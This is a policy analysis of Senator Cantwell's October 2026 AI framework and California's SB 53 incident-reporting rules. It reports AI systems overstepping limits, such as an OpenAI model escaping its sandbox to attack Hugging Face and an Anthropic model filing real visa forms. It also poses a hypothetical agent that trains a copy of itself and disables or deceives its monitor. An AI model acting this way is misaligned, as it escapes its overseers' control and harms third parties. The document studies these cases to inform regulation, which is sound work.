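# Reporting serious AI failures: Senator Cantwell's October 2026 framework compared with California and EU law

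## Senator Cantwell's framework and the idea of incident reporting

On 7 October 2026, Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington State, published a framework for governing the most advanced AI systems. Federal experts would write binding safety standards, government and independent experts would test AI systems against them, and developers would have to report serious failures. California and the European Union already impose reporting duties on developers, but Congress has passed no equivalent. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes its confines.

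### What Cantwell published

Cantwell leads the minority party's members on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation as its ranking member, and she previously chaired it. AI policy falls within the committee's jurisdiction, so her views matter to anyone who hopes to advance a bill on it.

Senator Cantwell's framework has six principles, listed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026): enforceable federal safety standards; continuous testing, review and auditing; transparency and accountability; partnerships between government and industry; protections for children and workers, with human oversight of consequential AI; and American leadership in getting other countries to adopt common standards.

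The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and would update the standards as the technology changed. The dangers on Cantwell's list include AI-enabled cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of human control, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaping from secure testing environments. Systems able to improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would face closer review. No covered model should be released until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets the standards.

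The framework places reporting under transparency and accountability. Developers would have to tell the public about their models' potential risks and what they had done to reduce them, and to report safety incidents. The duty to report incidents depends heavily on the standards. If a NIST standard required agents under test to stay inside a sealed environment, an escape would clearly breach it. Without such a standard, each company has to judge whether its own system failed.

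Reporting also covers failures that an audit before release cannot, because some happen while a developer is still testing a model, months before any decision to release it. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

The framework does not yet contain legislative text, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), but a Democratic committee aide said that it could develop into more than one bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had already complained that most proposals for frontier AI stop at principles. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that principles are necessary but argues that "principles alone seldom make for useful legislative text". The complaint applies with some force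 to incident reporting, because the effect of a reporting rule depends almost entirely on its definitions and deadlines.

### Frontier models and frontier developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee explains in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes rather than perform one specific task. The same model may draft a contract and look for flaws in a bank's software. This breadth makes it hard to list in advance the ways it might go wrong.

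The most advanced models also keep changing, so a law needs a threshold that companies can check their models against. Legislators usually base it on the computing power used to train a model, which the developer can estimate before training begins. The *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, combines computing power with computing cost, performance on evaluations, annual revenue and spending on research and development. It would exempt start-ups and very small companies.

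Cantwell's phrase "AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm" describes what the public worries about. Its drawback as a legal test is that companies test models partly to find out whether they could cause such harm. A bill would need a criterion that a company could apply to itself before testing.

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. The term excludes a hospital that uses a chatbot and a software firm that builds a product on another company's model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. With so few companies reporting, an agency could know each of them well, but it would struggle to publish anything about an incident without revealing which company was involved.

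### What an incident report is

An incident report is a developer's account to an authority of something that went wrong with an AI system, covering what the system did and when, what harm followed, and how the developer responded. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes the purpose of incident reporting as getting incidents identified, investigated and used to improve safety across the industry. An incident report achieves only part of this, by notifying an authority that there is something to investigate.

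*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 example of the kind of event involved. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's live website instead. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications this way, in May and August. It processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the government what had happened.

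Three other safety documents are easy to confuse with such a report, and the visa case helps to separate them.

A published safety plan describes what a developer intends to do. Anthropic's own proposal would require companies to adopt such a plan before they deploy a model, setting out how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. Even if a developer had committed in its plan to test models only on sealed copies of websites, readers could not have learned from the plan that one of those models had reached the live site.

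A pre-release test examines a model under conditions that the testers choose. The committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon may call for national security expertise, while an outside testing firm may be better placed to check whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Testers find only what they think to look for. In the visa case, a tester could have broken the practice form on purpose to see what the model did next, but the unexpected behaviour arose during a test designed for something else.

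An audit covers the developer as well as the model. Outsiders with access to confidential material check the developer's practices against its promises or a standard. An auditor could have asked whether the test environment was really sealed, and might have found the gap before the model did.

Unlike all of these, an incident report follows an event that nobody can schedule, and most of the evidence is held by the developer, which usually learns of the event first. A reporting duty therefore depends on the developer noticing the failure and being candid about it, which is a weakness. GovAI points out that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents breached and government evaluators. Testing and audits can help by giving outsiders another way to discover failures that a company missed or did not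 disclose.

Lawmakers tend to treat incident reporting and independent verification separately. The House bill summarised in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) covers them in different sections and would create licensed organisations to do the verification. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats independent verification, safety evidence before release and mandatory incident reporting as separate gaps in the law, so a government could close one without closing the others.

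### How Cantwell came to mandatory rules

Cantwell's earlier work on AI mainly aimed to build American capacity. She and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wrote the original FUTURE of AI Act. The act created a committee of outside experts to advise the government, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*. At an earlier hearing with Sam Altman of OpenAI and other industry leaders, she pressed for faster adoption of American AI around the world. She said the government's job was to have the right policies in place "so that our open AI standard wins the day", according to the committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*.

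Her next bill with Young includes safety standards, but companies would not have to follow them. Young introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) on 26 February 2026, with Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper as co-sponsors. It would establish in law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works on advanced AI. The centre was called the AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025. According to the Office of Sen. Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), CAISI would promote voluntary standards and set up testbeds with the national laboratories. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that CAISI would work with industry to develop the standards, along with benchmarks and transparency guidelines. Modern Action,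 a site that tracks legislation, lists the bill as in committee.

A month after the bill's introduction, Cantwell made a broader statement in response to the White House's AI framework. She said the country needed "a federal standard that sustains innovation" while assuring people that AI was safe and would not endanger national security. *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026), published in the AI & Tech Brief newsletter on 27 March, described her statement as the first credible sign that the parties might negotiate. Cantwell did not endorse the White House's provisions. In 2025 she had been the lead Democratic negotiator when Republicans twice tried to pass preemption, a federal override of state AI laws, and a federal standard could have the same effect. The passages quoted in the newsletter state goals but not how to achieve them, and they do not mention testing or incident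 reports.

By the summer she was arguing against voluntary arrangements outright. She did so at the telecommunications subcommittee's hearing on AI and communications networks on Thursday 30 July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Fischer Leads Hearing on AI in Communications Networks* (2026) and the written testimony both give that date; the file name of the committee's transcript of Cantwell's remarks indicates 30 June, evidently by mistake. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cantwell Q&A* (2026) she rejects letting AI companies certify their own safety, adding that self-certification "certainly hasn't worked out in aviation". She wanted the government's own specialists involved, especially where biological or nuclear weapons were concerned.

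Cantwell questioned Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, that day. In his written statement, *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), he described a cybersecurity regime in which companies test their systems and disclose incidents voluntarily, and he called it insufficient. He proposed mandatory testing by government agencies before a model is deployed. Cantwell also asked about testing, as well as security and international rules. She did not ask for a duty to report incidents, although the subject came up because a company had chosen to disclose one.

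In September she again raised independent safety testing, on which she said Congress had "lost three years" (Schlosser, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI ‘swarms’*). She also joined 16 colleagues in asking President Trump to negotiate guardrails on frontier AI with China (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). That request is similar to the last of her six principles.

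The October framework combines these positions and makes reporting failures compulsory. Cantwell says she has promoted many of its principles for years, which is fair for federal standards and testing. But S. 3952, which she co-sponsored, would have CAISI write voluntary standards. A little over seven months later, she wanted standards that companies must meet before releasing a model. Roll Call calls the framework an evolution of her earlier work, at a time when safety concerns about the industry had grown sharply.

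### Four questions for a reporting rule

Any law that imposes a duty to report serious AI failures has to settle four questions, and the California and EU rules can be compared with Cantwell's framework on each.

A rule can require developers to report only failures that cause actual harm, such as deaths or property damage, or it can also cover failures that happened to hurt nobody. The first kind of rule would not cover the 20 visa applications, although they revealed a good deal about how the model behaved when it met an obstacle to carrying out its instructions.

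Whoever receives the reports needs staff who can understand a technical account and the authority to ask for more information. An emergency management office, a standards agency and an intelligence service would each look for different things in the same report. Under the House bill that Representative Trahan's office summarised, reports of "critical safety incidents" would go to a federal under secretary, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them.

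In the first days after a failure, a developer may know what its model did but have little idea why, so a short reporting deadline yields an incomplete report that the company will have to correct later. But waiting longer leaves other developers exposed to the same fault until the report arrives.

The question of consequences covers both the penalty for failing to report, which in the House bill could reach $1 million per violation per day, and whether the recipient of a report opens an investigation, warns other companies, or just files it. Cantwell's side has so far given only a range of possible penalties. The committee aide told Roll Call that they could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, and that the mechanism would have to be worked out as the framework became a bill.

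## What the framework would have developers report

The phrase "serious failures" comes from the statement Cantwell issued with her framework. In the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, she calls for "clear safety standards, continuous testing, and reporting of serious failures" but does not define the phrase. The best guide to the framework's own wording on incidents is Roll Call, which reports that frontier developers would have to disclose potential risks and mitigation publicly. They would also have to report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", the only words on incidents that the article quotes directly from the framework. The article explains the term as an AI model developing itself or other models without human instruction, but that explanation is not in quotation marks and may be the reporter's paraphrase.

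Roll Call's article gives no recipient, deadline or minimum level of harm for the incident reports. The framework may still specify these, since a short news article would probably leave such details out. The article's only information on penalties comes from a committee aide's remarks. It clearly identifies only one reportable event, unsafe recursive self-improvement, though the word "including" implies that there are others.

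### Failures, incidents and public disclosures

"Serious failure" and "safety incident" could cover different events. The word "serious" sets a threshold of severity, whereas a duty to report safety incidents might extend to near misses and minor lapses. "Failure" also implies that something did not work as intended, and a bill would have to specify whether that something is the model, its safeguards or the company's procedures.

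The Hugging Face attack shows why it matters whether a law covers failures of containment as well as failures of a model. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking abilities fully. The models got around their isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target. The models hacked rather well, but the isolation failed. If a law covered only failures of a model, a developer could argue that a model with reduced safeguards had behaved much as expected. That argument would not work if the law also covered failures of containment.

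Recursive self-improvement fits the word "failure" even less well. A model that improved itself overnight might work better than anyone at the company had hoped, and the only failure would be that humans hadn't directed the work. If the framework's one known example is representative, a "serious failure" includes a serious lapse in control, even if the system worked and nobody was hurt. One example is limited evidence for this reading, but the reading reconciles Cantwell's statement with the framework's wording.

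The duty to disclose risks and mitigation has a different purpose. It is meant to inform the public, and a company can publish the information before anything has gone wrong. Roll Call uses the word "publicly" for this duty but not for incident reports. Keeping the two separate is practical because a report on a recent escape might describe a weakness that others could still exploit.

Public disclosures could still help settle what counts as an incident. Suppose a developer has told the public that it tests hacking agents on a network with no route to the internet. If an agent then reaches the internet, a safeguard the company described has failed, and a regulator can establish this without debating severity. The safety frameworks that companies already publish would be an obvious source of such commitments, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses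 AI companies' safety practices, found that they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. A regulator would have little to check if a company promised only to isolate agents "appropriately".

### Whether the catastrophic risks are also reportable events

The press release has a longer list of dangers, but it appears under federal standards. The list includes cyberattacks, biological threats, agents that escape their test environments and "automated improvement". Roll Call does not connect the list to the reporting duty, so it is an inference that developers would have to report these dangers.

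This reading has some support. The framework lists self-improvement among the risks that the standards must address and also uses it as the example of a reportable incident, which suggests that Cantwell's staff had the same dangers in mind in both places. It would also be odd to impose binding standards on developers without asking them to report serious breaches.

However, the list specifies risks for NIST to write standards about, and a risk can exist without any event to start a reporting deadline. For example, a model may have the potential to escape human control for as long as it exists. The House bill treats risks and incidents separately. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, developers would report critical safety incidents, and large frontier developers would also have to report catastrophic risk arising from their models, including from internal use.

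Each item on the list would need further drafting before a company could apply it. In a cyberattack, a criminal may have used the model as a tool, or the model may have acted without anyone directing it, as in the Hugging Face case. A developer has a fair chance of finding an undirected attack in its own records, but it may learn of a criminal's attack only when an investigator calls, or never. Congress would also have to decide whether developers must report attempted attacks. GovAI's list of recent incidents includes AI agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, which a rule covering only successful attacks could miss.

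Biological and chemical threats are harder still. If a model answers a request for help in making a pathogen more dangerous, its safeguard has failed, although the user may be a curious student who will never act on the answer. A rule that required a report only after someone acted on the answer would lose most of the advance warning, but one that covered every such answer would send the authorities many reports about harmless users.

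An escape from a test environment is by far the easiest item to turn into a reporting rule, because the developer can define the boundary before the test begins, but a bill would still have to specify which boundary counts. If OpenAI's models had got no further than the company's own research infrastructure, they would have left the test environment without touching anyone else's systems. There is a good case for reporting that too. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging earlier, during AI development. A rule limited to harm outside the company would miss many early signs of those risks.

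The list may also be too narrow. The press release presents the framework as a response to catastrophic risks "and other AI harms", and one of the six principles covers children, workers and AI used in consequential decisions. If a chatbot encouraged a child to hurt herself, most people would call that a serious failure, but it matches nothing on NIST's list. A bill would have to specify whether developers must report only failures related to catastrophic risks or also those related to the other harms the framework covers. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both define what must be reported, SB 53 by listing kinds of event and the AI Act by listing kinds of harm.

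Cantwell wants specialised standards for open-source models, to reduce catastrophic misuse while giving developers clear guidance. Reporting is harder for these models because the developer cannot see what people do with the copies they download. A reporting rule could reasonably cover only what the developer finds out.

### Unsafe recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a worry because each model could help build a more capable one, until the process moved too fast for people to check. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) defines it as the ability of powerful models to build ever more powerful AI. Roll Call's explanation concerns what a model does, which suits a reporting rule better because an action such as an unauthorised training run starts on a particular date, while a model may have an ability for months before using it.

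A good deal of what the phrase might cover is ordinary work. AI already writes much of the leading laboratories' code, so a rule covering any model that helped build its successor would probably cover every new frontier model. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

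An engineer might ask a group of agents to make the company's next model cheaper to train. Over a weekend, the agents write new code, run 200 small experiments and recommend a different mix of training data. On Monday, the engineer checks the results, approves the change and starts the full training run. The agents did nearly all the work, and the next model may be much better for it. But a person set the task and decided what to do with the results, so on Roll Call's explanation the company would have nothing to report. That seems right, because otherwise the authorities would receive a steady supply of reports about ordinary development work.

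Suppose the engineer asks an agent to repair a broken evaluation script. The agent finds a password for the company's training computers, trains a copy of itself to score higher on the evaluation, and switches off the monitor that would have flagged the job. Staff find the copy three days later and delete it. Nobody had asked for a new model, and the agent disabled a safety control to make one. The incident should be reportable even though it did no damage, because the next copy might get further before anyone noticed.

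The phrase "without human instruction" leads to the right result in both cases, but it would not always. Suppose a company tells its agents to keep improving a model and then leaves them unsupervised for a month, with each version training the next and staff checking only a weekly score. Because a human gave the initial instruction, a literal reading would exempt the whole month's work, even though it is closer to the process people fear than the unauthorised copy is.

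A literal reading can also cover events that no federal agency needs to know about. For example, an agent asked to sort customer emails might decide to train a small spam filter, which would count as developing another model without human instruction.

What developers would have to report therefore depends a good deal on how a bill defines "unsafe". The definition should exclude the spam filter and preferably include the month of unsupervised training. The press release proposes heightened review for systems "capable of self-improvement that may bypass safety controls", so a bill could define self-improvement as unsafe when it actually bypasses those controls. That definition would cover the agent that switched off the monitor, but not the unsupervised month, because the agents had no controls to bypass.

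Another possibility is to judge safety by the resulting model. Google DeepMind's safety policy, as quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), uses similar language when it warns of the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". But that passage concerns people misusing models that can speed up AI progress, and someone who misuses a model has usually given it an instruction. A test based on the result would also require a company to evaluate the new model before it knew whether it had anything to report. In the case of the copied agent, the staff might delete the evidence before that evaluation.

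Congress could instead borrow the thresholds at which companies tighten their own safeguards. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) records two that Anthropic was using in September 2025. One applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the other to a model that could dramatically accelerate AI development, for example through recursive self-improvement. Because these thresholds describe abilities, reaching one might justify a single notice to the government, but the company would remain above it every day afterward, so regulators could not use it to identify later incidents. Each company also sets its own thresholds, so the most cautious company might have the most to report.

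A more workable test would be whether a person authorised the training run that produced the new model, and whether someone reviewed the result before the company used it. A bill could require fresh approval for each version, so that the rule covered the unsupervised month, and set a minimum amount of computing power to exclude the spam filter. Companies could check all this against their own records, which can be very detailed. Thompson notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing and often wrote out their reasoning. A company that kept such messages could usually find out whether anyone had told its agents to train a model.

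Even a well-drafted incident rule would miss gradual change. A company might hand a little more of its research to AI each month, with proper approval every time, until its staff were approving work they no longer understood. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) addresses this better than incident reports do, by requiring developers to disclose how humans oversee automated AI research, using metrics that outsiders can audit. Developers would file quarterly, because ARI regards automated research as the capability most likely to outrun any fixed cycle for reviewing standards. They would also have four business days to disclose a material change, though someone would still have to define that term. Congress could require both the quarterly figures, which would reveal a slow loss of oversight, and incident reports, which would cover events such as an agent training an unauthorised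 copy of itself.

Developers could start reporting unauthorised training runs straight away, but they cannot report gradual self-improvement consistently until there is an agreed way to measure it. OpenAI has proposed that NIST's CAISI set the method. In its commentary on that proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that the obligations must be met in sequence and have unstated prerequisites. Much the same is true of Cantwell's reporting duty.

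### Penalties

The title of Cantwell's third principle refers to "consequences", but the framework's supporters have not yet agreed what these would be. The committee aide, who spoke to Roll Call anonymously, left open whether a given violation would bring civil or criminal penalties. Cantwell's staff and any partners who joined the effort would work that out while drafting the bill.

A developer could violate such a law by breaching a NIST standard, missing a reporting deadline, failing to report or submitting a report it knew to be false. The aide did not say which of these might be a crime. Knowingly lying would be the easiest to prosecute, because federal law already makes it a crime to give a federal agency a materially false statement. Prosecuting a company for failing to report "unsafe" self-improvement would be much harder without a definition of the term, since American courts expect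 a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids. Courts are less strict about fair notice when the penalty is a civil fine, as it is in the House bill.

The penalties also affect how companies will interpret the definition. If reporting a failure exposed a developer to a fine for the failure itself, its lawyers would have a strong incentive to decide that the episode had been safe. A bill could reduce that incentive by punishing concealment more heavily than the failure.

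The aide said the framework could become more than one bill. If Congress passed the reporting duty before the safety standards, developers would have to report unsafe self-improvement without a federal standard for what counts as unsafe, and would face penalties for judging wrongly. The simplest remedy would be to define the reportable events in the reporting bill.

Cantwell would need Republican partners for this, and the aide said the aim was bipartisan legislation. When she published the framework, she was not involved in negotiating the AI bill that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said he was preparing. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, had spoken of a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and wanted a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. Cantwell has worked with at least one Republican, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who chairs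 the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes their joint letter pressing the administration for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and the cyber threats AI creates.

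## California's rule: critical safety incidents under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, already specifies most of what Cantwell's framework leaves open. It defines the events that developers must report, names the office that receives the reports and sets deadlines.

SB 53 is a compromise that followed Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Newsom then convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's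 approach, "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state would check their claims.

SB 53 tries to put that advice into practice with what a California Assembly committee called "a very light-touch approach". An earlier draft included annual third-party audits starting in 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final law has none. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

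### Who must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) identifies frontier developers by computing power. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run, fine-tuning and other later changes. A developer is covered once it starts training a model that it intends to take over that threshold, so the law can apply long before the company has a product to sell. A business that adapts another company's model is generally not covered, because it must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

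SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a model misbehaved during training, before passing that threshold, the developer could argue that there was not yet a frontier model to report on.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is their plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk.

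Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A company could build a smaller model that was very good at hacking and not have to report incidents involving it to the state. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary. For now, the law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

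### The definition of catastrophic risk

Two of the four kinds of reportable incident depend on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at 100.

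The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

A high death toll is therefore not enough by itself. Bad advice is not on the list, even if a model gave hospitals bad advice about drug doses and 200 patients died. The deaths also might not count as a single incident.

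Property can be intangible, which probably includes data, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. This exclusion matters because a frightening incident could easily cut a company's market value by billions of dollars without destroying anything. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, information that was already available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

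### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 has no general category for serious failures. An event is a critical safety incident only if it matches one of four descriptions.

The first concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Unauthorised access to the weights, or altering or stealing them, is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the country's most capable model, the developer would not have to report it to California under this heading until someone was hurt as a result. The injury might happen a year later on another continent, and the developer would have to learn of it and trace it to the stolen copy. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which also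 covers property damage from stolen weights.

The second kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Here too, harm must have occurred, and the natural reading is that it must reach the figures in the definition of catastrophic risk. The state could argue that any harm counts if it came from a risk that might have grown that large. The wording does not rule this out, but a risk of mass casualties has hardly materialised until there are mass casualties. California would learn of 50 deaths without a report, but it might need one to learn that an AI model had contributed to them. This is the only kind of incident for which damage to property is enough.

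Loss of control of a frontier model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of a shipping company's data, but nobody was hurt, the damage would be below $1 billion. The developer would then have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived it. If a technician broke a wrist in the rush to shut down the servers, the loss of control would arguably have caused an injury. The statute does not define loss of control, so the developer must also judge whether a model that ignored an instruction for ten minutes was ever out of its control.

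The last kind of incident, in which a model deceives its own developer, does not require any harm to have occurred. But the model must use deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deceiving a customer does not count, nor does defeating a safeguard openly. The developer also need not report deception that arose in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible, because researchers who test models for deception would otherwise have to report every test that elicited it.

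Under the statute, this exception applies only to deception, and only during tests meant to bring it out. If a model falsified its logs during a test of its programming ability, the developer could not rely on the exception. Mission Local describes the exception more broadly, saying that SB 53's reportable incidents in general happen outside an evaluation.

Small details can determine whether an incident is reportable. In the earlier example, an agent trained an unauthorised copy of itself and switched off the monitor. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply, and switching off a monitor subverts it without necessarily deceiving anyone. If the agent had fed the monitor false readings instead, the developer would have to decide whether the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Engineers could disagree about that in good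 faith, and the company makes the first decision in private.

SB 53 thus covers only one kind of near miss. Winshell contrasted it with New York's bill, which was still pending when Newsom signed SB 53 and could cover events before any harm occurred.

### Filing a report

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires.

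The deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, which may come well after the first sign of trouble. Suppose engineers notice gaps in a model's logs on 3 March and establish on 20 March that the model had been hiding its actions. The company would say it had until 4 April to report. The attorney general might reply that the company should have recognised the incident sooner. The statute does not define discovery, so a court would have to decide.

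The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The developer need not explain the cause, attach logs or describe what it has changed since. It may, but need not, amend the report as it learns more. SB 53's incident rules do not specify what data developers must preserve or require them to make plans to fix failures, both of which GovAI recommends for reporting laws.

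If a critical safety incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering the danger. This can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, not necessarily Cal OES, so a call to the FBI might be enough. The developer should presumably still send Cal OES the ordinary report within 15 days, but there is a little doubt about this because the statute makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one.

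The 24-hour duty is a weak early warning because it applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred, and every kind of incident except deception requires that someone has already been harmed. If a model had escaped its developer's control and was about to cause its first injury, but had not deceived anyone, the clause would not strictly require the developer to report it, though any responsible company would call the police anyway.

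Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for both developers and the public. The statute prescribes the same four items for every report, including whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model, which an outsider would rarely know. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. The public channel could still be useful, because the victim of an attack may notice it before the developer does.

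### Who can read the reports

Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law that journalists and citizens use to request state documents. Cal OES and the attorney general may share the reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's own cybersecurity. The law does not list other AI companies as recipients, so if one developer reported a flaw that its competitors' models shared, Cal OES would have no clear way under the law to warn those competitors.

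The public will learn about incidents mainly from an annual report, in which Cal OES must anonymise and aggregate the information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a due date for every year until 2038. The reports may contain little more than counts, because there are so few frontier developers that further detail could identify the company involved.

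Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, even if no incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to Cal OES in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may see material about internal use, which is a stricter limit than for incident reports in general.

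These summaries could partly make up for the narrow definition of an incident. A large developer's framework has to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company, so a candid summary might describe an episode in which a model did this and hurt nobody. But the summaries only have to cover assessments, not events, so a less candid developer could describe its general approach at length and leave the episode out, as long as it said nothing materially false or misleading.

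### Penalties and enforcement

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on severity. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a developer with revenue below $500 million would have to report incidents but would face no civil penalty under that clause for failing to do so. Few companies that size can afford to train a frontier model, although a well-funded start-up might.

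For a company just above the revenue threshold, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers the share is far smaller. The House bill described earlier has the same maximum but applies it per day, so failing to report for a month could cost $30 million. SB 53's fines are too small to deter a large company by themselves, and the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably worry the company's executives more.

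SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but not simply for having an incident, so it may sometimes cover failures that developers don't have to report. For example, if an agent escaped from a network that the developer's framework said would stay isolated, and injured nobody, the developer might not have to report the escape to Cal OES but still have violated the law. The attorney general can also investigate an event that nobody had to report, as Rob Bonta has announced he is doing with the Hugging Face attack.

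But the attorney general must first learn of the failure. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer who thought the company had wrongly decided not to file a report could use either route.

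### The first year

On 10 August 2026, the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face attack. A Cal OES official said the attack had not met the law's reporting threshold, and the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

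Her doubt is hard for outsiders to resolve. If developers have filed no reports, it may be because nothing has met the definition or because companies have interpreted it in their own favour. Bauer-Kahan herself said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the thresholds when the law passed. Cal OES's page about the portal gives no count of reports, and the exemption from the Public Records Act keeps journalists from requesting them. The first annual report may supply a number, but a count of zero would be consistent with either explanation.

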